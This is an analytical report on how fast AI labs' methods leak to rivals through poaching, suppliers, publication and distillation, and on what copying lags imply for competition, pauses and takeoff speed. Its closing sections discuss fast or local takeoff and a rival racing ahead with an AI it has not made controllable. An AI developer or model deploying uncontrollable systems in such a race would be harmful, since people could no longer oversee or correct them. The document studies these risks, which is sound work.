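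In November 2025 the British government published a working paper on reforming non-compete clauses. Its options included a complete ban, and a ban below a certain salary combined with a three-month limit above it, according to Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) gives £125,140 as one possible threshold. The Competition and Markets Authority backed a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. Leading AI researchers earn far more than £125,140, so they would still have to wait before joining a rival under the combined option, but much of what they know would still be up to date after three months.

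Trade-secret law applies in California, and xAI relied on it when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained source code and other secrets by poaching xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she did so because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

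xAI tried again with a narrower claim about one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June and did not allow another. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work, and thought that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did so. Li never worked for OpenAI, which says it never acquired any of xAI's secrets.

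Individuals face a greater legal risk than the companies that recruit them. xAI sued Li separately, and the FBI has investigated whether Li stole trade secrets, which Li denies. Apple and OpenAI are also suing each other over staff who changed employers, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* describes a dispute about hardware, and no court has decided it. So far, the law seems to do much more to stop people from taking files than from using what they remember.

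### What labs still publish

Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The best open-weight models now take about six months to match the frontier, so a follower that waited for an embargoed paper would often learn the method only after other followers had reached the same level by other means.

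Meta changed even more abruptly. It had let people download its Llama models, but kept Muse Spark's weights private. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Chinese labs now publish much of the detailed work on training methods. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two approaches that failed, which is knowledge that usually spreads only when staff change labs. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 explains how the company generated practice tasks for agents, and Z.ai has described the software it uses to speed up reinforcement learning. American labs can read all of this but publish little in return, so the leaders may now copy their followers' methods faster than the followers can copy theirs.

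Economists have found that published science spreads faster than other industrial knowledge. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to pass between American companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI methods spread much faster than either, but the comparison suggests that labs slow their rivals down when they stop publishing.

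Secrecy may also drive staff away. Zeki's researchers told Fortune that DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for people who care about research. If some of those people leave for competitors as a result, they will take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them.

### Suppliers that sell to several labs

Labs buy many of their reinforcement learning tasks as environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies that sell them. Some copy the websites of well-known businesses so that models can learn to order a meal or fill in a form. Each copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, so its collection would have cost several million dollars, which any well-funded follower could afford.

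Kourabi and Patel also describe a public method for making coding environments:

1. Collect changes that programmers have made to public software projects, and keep those that fix a clearly described problem and come with tests.
2. Have a language model work out how to install each program.
3. Run the tests before and after the programmer's change. Keep the task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks.

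One project got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 changes, or just under 5%. Because the public supply is limited, private code has become valuable, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to get their code.

A supplier can carry knowledge between labs by selling the same product to several of them, or by using what it learns from one customer to make better products for the next. Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer and sometimes gives it advice on building environments. Most of the contracts are exclusive, which should prevent simple resale, but the supplier's engineers may still use what they learned when they build products for other labs.

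After Meta invested in Scale AI, several labs mostly stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. OpenAI is building its own team to produce data, and xAI has had one from the start. Suppliers' own staff can also leak information to competitors. Scale alleges that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some of them about a large customer, and shared them with a competitor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025).

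Some suppliers probably sell to both American and Chinese labs. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, one of the largest, has sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They don't say what they base this on.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a more specific account, based on off-the-record conversations in Beijing. In the example people gave, an American lab pays about $10 million for an expertly labelled dataset, and the supplier agrees not to resell it for one or two months. Chinese labs then buy part of the dataset for $1 million to $2 million. If buying the data took another month and training on it took two, the Chinese labs would be four or five months behind, which is close to the lag on public benchmarks. This match is weak support for the account,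 because almost any explanation involving a few months' delay would fit equally well.

AI Proem did not verify the account and says it omits a lot. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion further tokens, far more than a lab would need if it were only buying answers. A purchased environment contains tasks and a way to grade them, but not the training method or a strong base model.

### How fast secrets leaked in other industries

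*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a 1985 paper by the economist Edwin Mansfield, reported a survey of 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

Knowing how something works is not the same as being able to make it. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner had studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the original firms estimated what imitation would take. The study compared the imitator's cost and time with the innovator's:

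cost ratio = cost of imitating ÷ cost of innovating

time ratio = time to imitate ÷ time to innovate

Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that copying a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a rival would need about eight and a half months to copy something that took a year to develop. But for about half the products, copying took either less than 40% as long as the original development or longer than it, so a rival might easily need less than five months or more than a year.

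Patents did little to hinder imitation. They raised its cost by a median of 11%, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

AI labs have often copied rivals in less time than the average industrial secret took to leak. Facebook, David Baker's laboratory and DeepMind each produced a working counterpart to a rival's breakthrough in about seven months. Copying has also been cheaper than in the industries Mansfield and colleagues studied. Computing for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about 12% as much as for the original. However, much of that saving came from newer chips, and Mansfield and colleagues counted the costs of factories and marketing as well as research.

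The AI cases are also all famous, whereas Mansfield and colleagues chose their products more or less at random, and nearly 30% of those products had no imitator yet. The average lag for a fair sample of AI methods might be considerably longer.

Mansfield and colleagues also counted from a different point, the start of the imitator's research, whereas the lags for AI are counted from when the original became public. By their method, Meta's copy of GPT-3 took only 78 days.

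A training method is a process, and Scherer (2015) notes that processes are easier to keep secret than products. Anyone who buys a new machine can take it apart, but customers of a closed model never see how its developer trained it. This protection may not last, since Mansfield's survey found that details of new processes also leaked within about a year.

Imitating a product cost at least as much as developing the original in about one case in seven. Mansfield found that this was often because the innovator had better know-how from long experience with similar products. Patents did not reveal this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it for some time. Meta tried to buy similar know-how in 2025 by hiring people who had it, but still needed more than a year to reach the frontier.

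## Do leading labs have lasting secrets, or mainly more compute?

Leading labs may stay ahead because they have know-how of the kind Meta tried to buy in 2025, or because they have more computing power (compute). A lab with a lasting secret would get better results than its rivals from the same amount of compute, year after year, while one that was merely richer would do about as well as any rival that spent as much.

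In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to distinguish the effect of lasting secrets from that of more compute, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

### The "secret sauce" study

For each model, Mertens and colleagues took the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted this equation to all the models:

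log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The 0.79 means ten times as much compute would raise a model's corrected score from 50% to about 69%.

The period effect is what developers in general gained over time without using more compute, through methods that everyone shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better one company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is whatever sets a model apart from its own developer's other models. Each effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

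compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to March 2025, is 0.69. This means a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

Developer effects range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. Differences within a company are also large. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute.

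Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, because the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The split is different for small models. The table breaks two changes, measured in log-odds, into their parts. The first is the rise in the best score from 30.2% to 84.6%. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

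| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Among small models, the compute used fell 50-fold while the score hardly changed, and developers' own methods mattered about as much as shared ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers' own methods do more to reduce the compute small models need than to improve frontier models.

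### How far to trust the 80–90%

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the top of both ranges, with every chip running at full 16-bit speed, gives only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. A more realistic third of full speed gives about 5 × 10²⁶. Using that figure would lower compute's contribution from 2.9 to about 2.2, if the rest of the equation stayed the same. Compute would still be the largest factor, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look so unusually inefficient.

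A second, more damaging error affects a check in which Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the closed models whose compute they had taken from that outside source. DeepSeek-V3 became the best model, and compute still contributed the most, at 1.5. But they put V3's compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times Epoch AI's estimate. They seem to have counted all of its parameters, although V3 uses only a small fraction of them for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why a company known for efficiency has the smallest effect of any major developer.

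The study also provides little evidence about the labs most likely to have secrets. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute, but the margin of error runs from roughly a fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise, and none of the three companies differs significantly from the small developers. In a separate regression on larger models, the three are within a factor of three of one another, which suggests that none had a big, lasting advantage over the other two, though those estimates are also imprecise.

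Short-lived secrets are even harder to detect, because each developer gets one fixed effect for the whole 30 months. Suppose a lab had a method that helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute, but rivals copied it after six months. If the lab released models at a steady rate, the advantage would apply to a fifth of them, and its developer effect would rise by a factor of only 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The rest of the advantage would be in the remainder, mixed with fine-tuning, luck and measurement error. Some of the 41-fold variation within companies could therefore come from secrets that lasted about as long as the usual lag between labs.

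A large developer effect doesn't necessarily come from a secret training method. Mertens and colleagues include good data and teacher models in their definition. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. The compute figure for a distilled model normally excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Much of the apparent 61-fold advantage may come from using teacher models in these ways, which any company with a strong teacher could do.

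The choice of test seems to matter less, since compute again explained about three-quarters of frontier performance on a set of hard mathematics problems. The period covered by the data matters more, because it ends two months after DeepSeek released R1. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

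Later in 2025, OpenAI's models showed why a lab shouldn't be judged only by the size of its biggest training run. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, and its successor, GPT-5, was better despite a smaller final training run. OpenAI was still spending more on compute for research and development, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

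### Where the rest of the compute goes

Most of that money pays for work that never becomes a product. Researchers test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data, and train models that the lab doesn't release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese labs that had published their accounts to sell shares.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
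|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

A follower that already knows what works should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run compute went into one video model, for which Denain and Wu had only a rough estimate. Without its video models, the share going to final runs would be about 12%. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save by copying.

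OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs alone. MiniMax's entire research compute budget would have covered less than a third of that, and Z.ai's less than half, so neither could have paid for those runs even if it had known all of OpenAI's methods and run no experiments.

The difference in spending remains large. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). For the same six months, MiniMax (2026) reported total research and development costs of $297 million, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) put Z.ai's at 2.1 billion yuan, or about $310 million. Anthropic spent about 15 times as much as the two combined. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, while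 the Chinese figures include salaries.

### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. A technique closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the larger lab still has ten times as much compute.

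Poorer labs have some advantages in inventing new methods. They have more reason to save compute, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute because their training runs are smaller. But richer labs can run more of the experiments that invention requires, and they can pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

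Leading labs benefit from copying as well as their followers, and may be quicker at it. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic got reasoning training to work within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If the rumour is right, a rich and well-prepared rival needs less time than the well-publicised lags of two to four months at other labs suggest.

That leaves distillation, which does favour the poorer lab but, by Epoch AI's guess, saves it only several-fold.

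The argument is weakest when somebody makes a very large breakthrough. On some science and mathematics tests, reasoning training was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, as much as the whole compute gap between rich and poor labs. If a poor lab had discovered it first, it could have drawn level with the leaders until they copied the method and were ten times ahead again. To stay level, it would have needed to keep the method secret. The discovery is evidence that breakthroughs this large happen, but not that poorer labs make them, because OpenAI made it.

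Smaller gains can also come without a bigger base model. Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3's coding and its ability to carry out long tasks through post-training alone (Ekonomim, *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*). The company also says a shortage of compute is holding back its business.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

This report has so far assumed that a method is worth the same multiple of compute to everyone who uses it, but some methods may be worth more to labs with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with various improvements removed and found that most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and that all the ones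 they tested together made it less than ten times as efficient.

They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023 gives these gains:

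| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have.

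With a method like this, copying can leave a follower further behind. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the new method multiplies the leader's effective compute by 15 and the follower's by 5. Once both have adopted it, the leader has 30 times as much effective compute, measured by how much the old method would have needed to get the same results. Measured by the new method, the gap is still tenfold, but each extra unit of compute now adds more capability.

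A small lab may also fail to notice that such a method is good, because the method shows little advantage in small-scale tests. Many other ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining and is cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Rich labs can afford to test ideas at large scale. By December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

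The evidence for all this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated to about 100,000 times as much, a step that Epoch AI calls heroic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates efficiency gains from released models, had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale. Mertens and colleagues did run a test, by checking whether extra compute became more valuable over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the increase was well within the margin of error. Their data also start long after the switch to transformers, so they could have missed the largest effect. (Neil Thompson is an author of both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.)

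Better data may explain much of the progress instead, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a lab could have had one without the other. However, the models were tiny, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for big ones. They add that work on recipes was probably most valuable for making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

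If data is that important, a leading lab's longest-lasting secret could be a dataset. A departing researcher can describe how the lab filtered its text, but can't reproduce trillions of tokens from memory. But much of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from datasets that anyone can download, and suppliers sell some of the other data to several labs.

### A lead that doesn't depend on secrecy

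If compute matters this much, a lab could publish its methods and still keep its lead. Followers could soon make a method work at a small size, so their method lag would be short, but their capability lag would be long because they couldn't afford to use the method at full size. The volunteers who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero were in this position.

Chips also take longer to get than ideas. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing since the end of 2025, under agreements of up to 20 years, and expects to pay for more capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Chinese labs also face export controls. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, had 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

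This kind of lead protects only the newest capabilities. As methods and data improve, followers need less compute to reach any given level, so they can match last year's best models. They could also get more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five richest developers together probably used less than half. A cloud company or government that controlled enough of the rest could become a serious competitor fairly quickly if it also had the methods.

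Among the richest labs, compute explains much less about who is ahead. xAI, for example, had plenty of compute but fell eight months behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all afford enormous training runs, so one of them could take the lead by keeping a method private for six months.

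## How does a lag translate into a lead, and into takeoff speed?

A lead of a given length is worth more when AI is improving quickly, as Kokotajlo argued, and a short formula shows how much more. Suppose that every lab's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and that a follower is L years behind. The follower now has what the leader had L years ago, so:

leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute = G^L

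The table shows how large a lead in effective compute a four-month lag represents, and how that lead changes if progress speeds up. It assumes that effective compute initially grows about tenfold a year, which is a round number.

| Speed of progress | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Ten times faster | 4 months | about 2,150-fold |
| Ten times faster | 12 days | 2.2-fold |

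At the faster speed, effective compute grows tenfold about every five weeks, which is more than a thousandfold in four months.

Effective compute and ability are different measures. Under Mertens and colleagues' equation, a 2.2-fold advantage in effective compute would raise a score of 50% on a broad multiple-choice test to about 57%, a difference many users wouldn't notice. A 2,150-fold advantage would raise the same 50% score to about 93%.

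An advantage that large may be impossible if labs run out of better methods to find. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI suddenly made research on methods 100 times faster. They think the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might halve five to ten times within weeks or months and then level off, a gain of between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold. Once the leader reached that limit, only the followers could still improve their methods, so the gap would close even if they copied slowly.

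### A simple model of copying

The formula takes the lag as given. A simple model can show how the lag depends on research and copying, though its numbers here are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Let D be the logarithm (to base 10) of the leader's advantage, so that D = 1 means a tenfold advantage. Then:

dD/dt = g(leader) − g(follower) − kD

The two g terms are each lab's progress from its own research, in factors of ten a year. The last term represents copying, which is proportional to the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. k is the rate at which copying closes the gap.

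Suppose the leader's research is worth a factor of ten a year (g = 1), the follower's is worth half as much on the logarithmic scale (g = 0.5), and k is 1.5 a year, which closes about 12% of the gap each month. The gap stops changing when copying exactly makes up for the follower's weaker research:

steady gap = (g(leader) − g(follower)) ÷ k = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33

This is a 2.2-fold advantage, or a lag of four months. Both labs then improve tenfold a year, and the follower gets half of its progress from copying.

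| What changes | Steady advantage | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2-fold | 4 months |
| Both labs' research is ten times faster | about 2,150-fold | 4 months |
| Research and copying are both ten times faster | 2.2-fold | 12 days |
| Only the leader's research is ten times faster | about 2 million-fold | 7.6 months |

In the last case, the lag less than doubles while the advantage grows a million times larger. At this rate of copying, the steady lag can't exceed eight months (1 ÷ k), even if the follower does no research of its own. So a lag that stays at a few months is poor evidence that the leader isn't pulling away. To judge that, an observer would also need to know how fast the leader was improving.

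A one-off jump works differently. Suppose the leader discovers a method that makes its computing power ten times as effective, so its advantage rises overnight from 2.2-fold to 22-fold. If nothing else changes, the extra gap fades with a half-life of:

ln 2 ÷ k = 0.69 ÷ 1.5 = 0.46 years, or about 5.5 months

Because D is a logarithm, each time the extra gap halves, the extra advantage falls to its square root. The extra advantage from the tenfold gain therefore shrinks to 3.2-fold after 5.5 months and 1.8-fold after 11 months.

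Fast copying limits how long the leader alone benefits from the jump, but it does not prevent the jump, since the leader gets the whole gain on the first day. Nor does it slow the world's progress by itself, because in the model the leader improves just as quickly whether its rivals copy it within a week or never. Rapid copying is therefore compatible with a discontinuous takeoff, even a very fast one. It does make a local takeoff less likely if followers have enough time to catch up. Three weeks after the jump, the followers in this example would have closed only about 8% of the extra gap, which would hardly matter in a takeoff as short as the one Yudkowsky expected.

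The model also lets a follower copy everything the leader has, which isn't possible with chips. If the leader always has three times as many chips, copying can narrow only the rest of the gap. With the original research and copying rates, the leader's steady advantage would then be 6.5-fold and the follower's lag nearly ten months. A single value of k also doesn't reflect how much faster some kinds of knowledge spread than others.

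### How long can a leader pause?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the same law of copying to a leader that slows down or stops. Gan measures the gap on a capability index rather than in effective compute. The index runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, which gives a half-life of about six and a half months.

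One might expect a leader with a six-month lead to lose it after a six-month pause. It actually takes longer, because the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and in the end it has only its own research to rely on. If that research runs at a constant speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ k

Here, u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example with the four-month lag, these are equal, so u = 1 and the follower needs 5.5 months to catch up. A leader can pause for longer when the follower depends more on copying.

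This matters for an argument by Dario Amodei, which Qian quotes in a recent essay. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead but can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. If the leader only slows down, it can keep its lead indefinitely as long as it stays faster than the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when the two have reached the same capability at the same date.

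Gan inferred how much followers rely on copying, rather than measuring it, by working backwards from the 12-month catch-up time, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. If research speed is constant, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from copying. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. A follower that was six months behind but kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, as Amodei's argument assumes.

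ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* provides some evidence on the real share. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American advances. It relies mainly on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The institute calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes half of it. The 13-month figure fits the lead formula well, since a 16-fold advantage is about 14 months of progress at tenfold a year. The estimate for distillation is less secure because it depends on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1.

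A slower leader also gives its followers less to copy. ChinaTalk suggests that if American labs held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. This would apply less to copying through departing staff or theft, which doesn't have to wait for a release.

Even a constant gap in capability can give the leader less time as the years pass. Suppose both sides agree to pause development but keep adding chips, so that an inspector who compared their models would see no change. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because by then it has far more computing power for its research.

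### Does fast copying speed up progress overall?

The analysis so far assumes that copying doesn't affect how much research the labs do or how well they do it. It probably affects both. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and ideas. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it lets more people build on it at little extra cost. Sharing also saves labs from repeating one another's work.

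An old counterargument from economics, usually associated with Joseph Schumpeter, is that firms invest in research partly because they expect to profit from it while nobody else can use the results. If rivals can use a new method at once, the inventor earns less from it and may do less research.

Bostrom thinks this matters more when a law or a change in industry norms pushes every developer towards openness than when one lab chooses to publish. One lab's decision would probably speed up progress, especially in theory and general methods, while an industry-wide push could speed it up or slow it down. But even one lab giving away its work might do harm. Bostrom cites a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, giving away inventions drives out so much commercial research that growth slows.

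Distillation, poaching and theft are more like a general rule that labs must share their research than a voluntary decision to share it, because they reduce the rewards of research for labs that never agreed to it. They also spread less knowledge than publication would, since a lab that distills a rival's model without learning the training method may have little to build on or pass on.

Labs would still have reasons to invest. A method takes time to copy even when its inventor publishes it, and a few months may be long enough to make money. A lab that does its own research is also better at understanding other people's. Some companies own assets that become more valuable when methods improve, such as a cloud provider's data centres. Many of the best researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Judging by Anthropic's huge commitments to computing, rapid copying has not yet made AI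 development look like a bad investment.

Suppose two equally good labs find new methods at the same rate, and half of what each one finds is new to the other. If they share everything immediately, their methods improve 1.5 times as fast. But sharing might also make research less profitable, leading both labs to cut back. Gan assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. By that rule, the labs would be back at their old speed if they cut their research computing by a little over half. If only a fifth of each lab's discoveries were new to the other, a cut of about 30% would cancel the benefit.

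Rivalry may also affect how hard labs try. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, presents a well-known economic model of this, which *Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites in its work on AI races. In the model, a firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. A little imitation nearly always makes the industry grow faster, because it brings rivals level more often, and level firms have the most to gain from getting ahead. Too much imitation slows growth, because a firm that gets ahead can't stay there long enough to profit.

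*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI firms whose research could cause a disaster, cites earlier work by Harris and Vickers on how firms become discouraged when they fall behind in a race. Fast copying could prevent some labs from giving up by keeping more of them within reach of the lead. But rivals can respond only to progress they know about. In the 2026 model, firms see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, which is closer to how frontier labs behave.

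Secrecy may also make progress more uneven. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how people in many fields set new records by improving on the current best. It predicts that records come faster in open systems, where everyone can start from the latest one. In closed systems, the record holder can keep making small improvements, while outsiders have to beat work they can't see and so depend more on rare leaps. If AI is similar, secrecy would slow the field but help the leader stay in front.

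These arguments suggest that copying at today's speed probably makes AI progress somewhat faster. Labs still invest heavily, and lags of several months give them time to profit from what they discover. Instant copying might have a different effect because it would remove that time. Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on speed, and was more concerned about how they would affect the race near the end.

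If everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so more developers will be close to the lead. Bostrom imagines a lab that has built an extremely capable AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. If the lab has close rivals, it might lose its lead by waiting, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without making its AI controllable. Fast copying could then shorten takeoff by making leaders afraid to slow down, even if it had no effect on how quickly anyone discovered new methods. Gan's result weakens this argument for followers that depend mostly on copying, since a pause would also deprive them of new methods to copy, but it does little to weaken it for rivals that can make the next advance by themselves.

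Some people who want a slower takeoff also want more sharing. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would make labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, to stop a few developers from gaining too much of it. Separately, it would deliberately slow research to gain time.

### What leads do takeoff scenarios assume?

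Published scenarios mostly assume that the leader stays months ahead, much as it does now.

| Scenario or estimate | Assumed lead |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, leading American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months |
| *AI 2027*, the same company over China's best in mid-2026 | about 6 months |
| *Why America Wins*, US over China through 2028 | 3 to 6 months |
| AI Futures Project in 2026, as Gan reports it | 4 to 8 months |
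| ChinaTalk's estimate of the real US lead in late 2026 | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 for models held back before release |

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why the American lead over China in *AI 2027* stays so small. Labs constantly learn one another's secrets, so neither country can get far ahead on methods. Governments could tighten security, but very strict rules would slow research, for example if researchers resigned rather than work without phones on a military base. The remaining source of advantage is computing power. The project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, but that American companies would divide theirs among many projects. It expected China to put 10% of the world's total into a single national effort, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company.

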